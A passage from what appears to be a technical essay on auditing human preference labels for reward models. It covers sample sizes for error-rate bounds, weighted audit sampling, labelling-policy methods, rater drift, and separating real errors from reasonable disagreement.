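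A small audit that finds no errors can't rule out a low error rate. If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, the company needs 3,000 checks with no errors.

These figures compare trusted labels with the verdict of a large panel. If the company has only one rater's label for each comparison, random errors make the hard set difficult to find. Suppose 55% of raters choose the wrong answer on hard comparisons and 27% do so on the rest. Among 10,000 comparisons, the expert will contradict the rater about 55 times on the hard set and 2,670 times elsewhere, so only 2% of the contradictions come from the hard set. The company can show these 2,730 comparisons to a larger panel, which requires no further trusted labels, but it will still miss the 45 hard comparisons that the first rater got right.

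The expert's own mistakes matter for the same reason. An expert who is wrong on 1% of ordinary comparisons produces about 99 false errors in a sample of 10,000, as many as the hard set produces.

Finding the hard set can take more trusted labels than learning which answers are right on it. In the repaired two-world model, one error-free trusted label on a hard question is enough to determine which world is true. A company that checks questions at random needs 100 trusted labels on average to get one, and has a 95% chance of finishing within 299. With a calibration oracle, it would need only one. But if the company has to train its own flag on 100 examples of error, it needs 10,000 trusted labels on average, even though the first example already shows which world is true.

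Training a flag is worthwhile when the hard set contains many separate things to learn. Suppose each hard question needs its own answer from an expert. The company trains a flag on a first random sample of 10,000 questions. The flag then catches 90% of hard questions but also marks 5% of ordinary ones, so about one in 6.5 marked questions is hard.

| Hard questions that need a trusted label | Trusted labels, random checks only | Trusted labels, with a flag trained on the first 10,000 |
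|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 12,600 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 15,900 |

The flag is also worth the effort if the company can reuse it, for instance on next year's prompts, or if it is much simpler than the reward. Suppose the hard set is one of 20 school subjects. The company can identify the subject from the first error, which takes about 100 checks to find, although every question in that subject may still need its own answer.

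### Auditing some comparisons more often than others

A company that already has a rough flag can audit the marked comparisons more often and still estimate the error rate for all of them. It gives each comparison i a chance a_i of an audit, decides at random, and weights each error by 1/a_i. If e_i is 1 when the raters' majority is wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N comparisons is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{e_i}{a_i}$$

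An error that had a 10% chance of being audited counts as ten errors, because about nine similar ones went unaudited. Doubly robust losses use the same weighting to train a model.

This example uses 10,000 comparisons and the flag from the last example, which marks 585 of them and misses 10 hard ones. In the middle row of the table, the chance of an audit is proportional to the square root of each group's error rate, the rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues derived.

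| Audit | Chance if marked | Chance if unmarked | Trusted labels | Errors found, on average | Estimate of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0%, typically off by 0.30 points |
| Unequal chances | 73% | 6.1% | 1,000 | 66 | 1.0%, typically off by 0.14 points |
| Marked only | 100% | 0% | 585 | 90 | Always 0.9% |

Auditing items with unequal chances finds more than six times as many errors as auditing them with equal chances, for the same money, and halves the typical mistake in the estimate. Auditing only flagged items finds even more errors, but would never find the 10 that the flag misses.

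Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) make this requirement explicit in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They rank language models by people's choices between their answers, and assume that every pair of models has some chance of being labelled on every kind of prompt. As in DB-DPO, the collected labels correct the bias in a model's predictions. Frauen and colleagues also derive a labelling policy that sets these chances to make the confidence intervals around the scores as narrow as the budget allows. The intervals remain valid even if the predictions come from a biased AI judge. But the method estimates what people prefer, so a company would have to replace people's choices with trusted labels to measure error.

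Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, or PCAL, also decides which kind of label to buy. In the setting that Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences*, study, two AI models each guess the answer to every item for free. For a price of 1, a person says which guess is closer to the truth, and for a higher price c, an expert supplies the true answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use a small set of items with true answers to estimate how informative each kind of label would be for different items.
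2. Give each item a chance p_true of a true answer and a chance p_pref of a preference alone. Choose the chances that make the final estimate as precise as possible, while keeping the average cost per item, c p_true + p_pref, within the budget.
3. Draw the labels at random and weight them by these chances.

If c is 20 and the budget is 1 per item, the company could buy true answers for 5% of items, or true answers for 2.5% and preferences for another 50%. Dong and colleagues prove that without some true answers, the estimate does not converge to the right value however many preferences the company buys. Preferences are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price. PCAL does at least as well as a natural baseline even when the first step's estimates are poor. This matters for an audit because a first sample of 500 would contain only about five errors if α is 1%.

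However, PCAL assumes that the person comparing the two guesses is always right. It models their preference as following from the true answer by a known rule. This assumption fails on the hard set, which is the part the company wants to measure. The company could instead treat its raters' labels as one of the free guesses and pay only for the expert.

Both methods also require choosing what to label using only information available before the answer is known. Letting the engineer skip comparisons breaks this rule. If the engineer skips half of the hard ones because they take too long, and the auditor leaves those out, the estimate of α will be about half the true value.

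### Testing the oracle's assumptions

A calibration oracle is a fixed function of the context, so it doesn't account for people improving with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of raters, individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. A flag trained on the first round of labels would have marked sentences that raters could by then judge correctly. A company can check for such a change by including old comparisons, whose correct answers it already knows, in the raters' work. With 450 labels in each period, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size, and it would need no new trusted labels.

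Gaikwad also assumes a constant bias strength and lists this as a limitation. The lower bound can allow for varying strength, but the oracle procedure also depends on the bias's direction. If raters lean 10 points one way on half of the hard set and 10 points the other way on the rest, the information per label is unchanged, but the vote over the whole hard set is a tie, whichever world is true. An auditor can look for this by sorting errors by subject and by the kind of answer raters favoured.

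Bias may also vary within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Chance alone could explain this, since people with a fixed 80% chance of choosing their usual favourite would agree with themselves about as often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the possibility that labels instead change with the rater's state. To test which explanation is right, a company can randomly assign the same comparisons to the beginning and end of a work shift. About 170 labels from each period are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 65%.

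The two-world model also assumes that every context comes from a fixed distribution, but what raters see keeps changing as the policy trains. An audit of last month's comparisons may therefore be out of date, so the company has to sample from the current policy's responses. For the same 80% chance of detecting an increase in α from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 trusted labels in each audit.

All of these tests depend on accurate trusted labels, except those that need only cheap labels. Having two experts separately judge some of the same comparisons can reveal their random mistakes. If each is independently wrong 1% of the time, they will disagree on about 2% of comparisons, which is more than the hard set's share. This check will not catch a mistake that both experts learned from the same textbook.

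Help from an AI model can create such shared mistakes. Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of their AI fact-checker's output on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. Compared with unaided raters, those who saw its verdict and reasoning were more accurate when the verdict was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right, and did not lower accuracy when it was wrong. Once raters had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the checker's full output made them less accurate overall. An expert who supplies trusted labels should therefore see the sources an AI model found but not its conclusion.

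Finally, an audit has to distinguish error from disagreement. Pyatkin, in *The Limits of Preferences*, a talk at a 2025 workshop, argued that annotators often diverge because they hold different views rather than because they made mistakes. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, but the labels they disagreed with are not necessarily wrong. Xu and colleagues came close to treating disagreement as error when they reversed every human label that conflicted with their reward model.

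Differences in taste can produce more apparent errors in an audit than real mistakes do. Suppose people reasonably differ on 10% of the company's comparisons, and the expert's taste conflicts with the majority's on half of these. A sample of 10,000 then contains 500 apparent errors and 100 real ones. To separate them, the company can use several trusted labellers with different priorities and count an error only when they all disagree with the raters. It also has to choose its questions carefully, because labellers agree more on some than on others. An engineer and a primary school teacher will agree that response B gives a false account of why an aeroplane stays up, but may not agree on which response is better for a ten-year-old.
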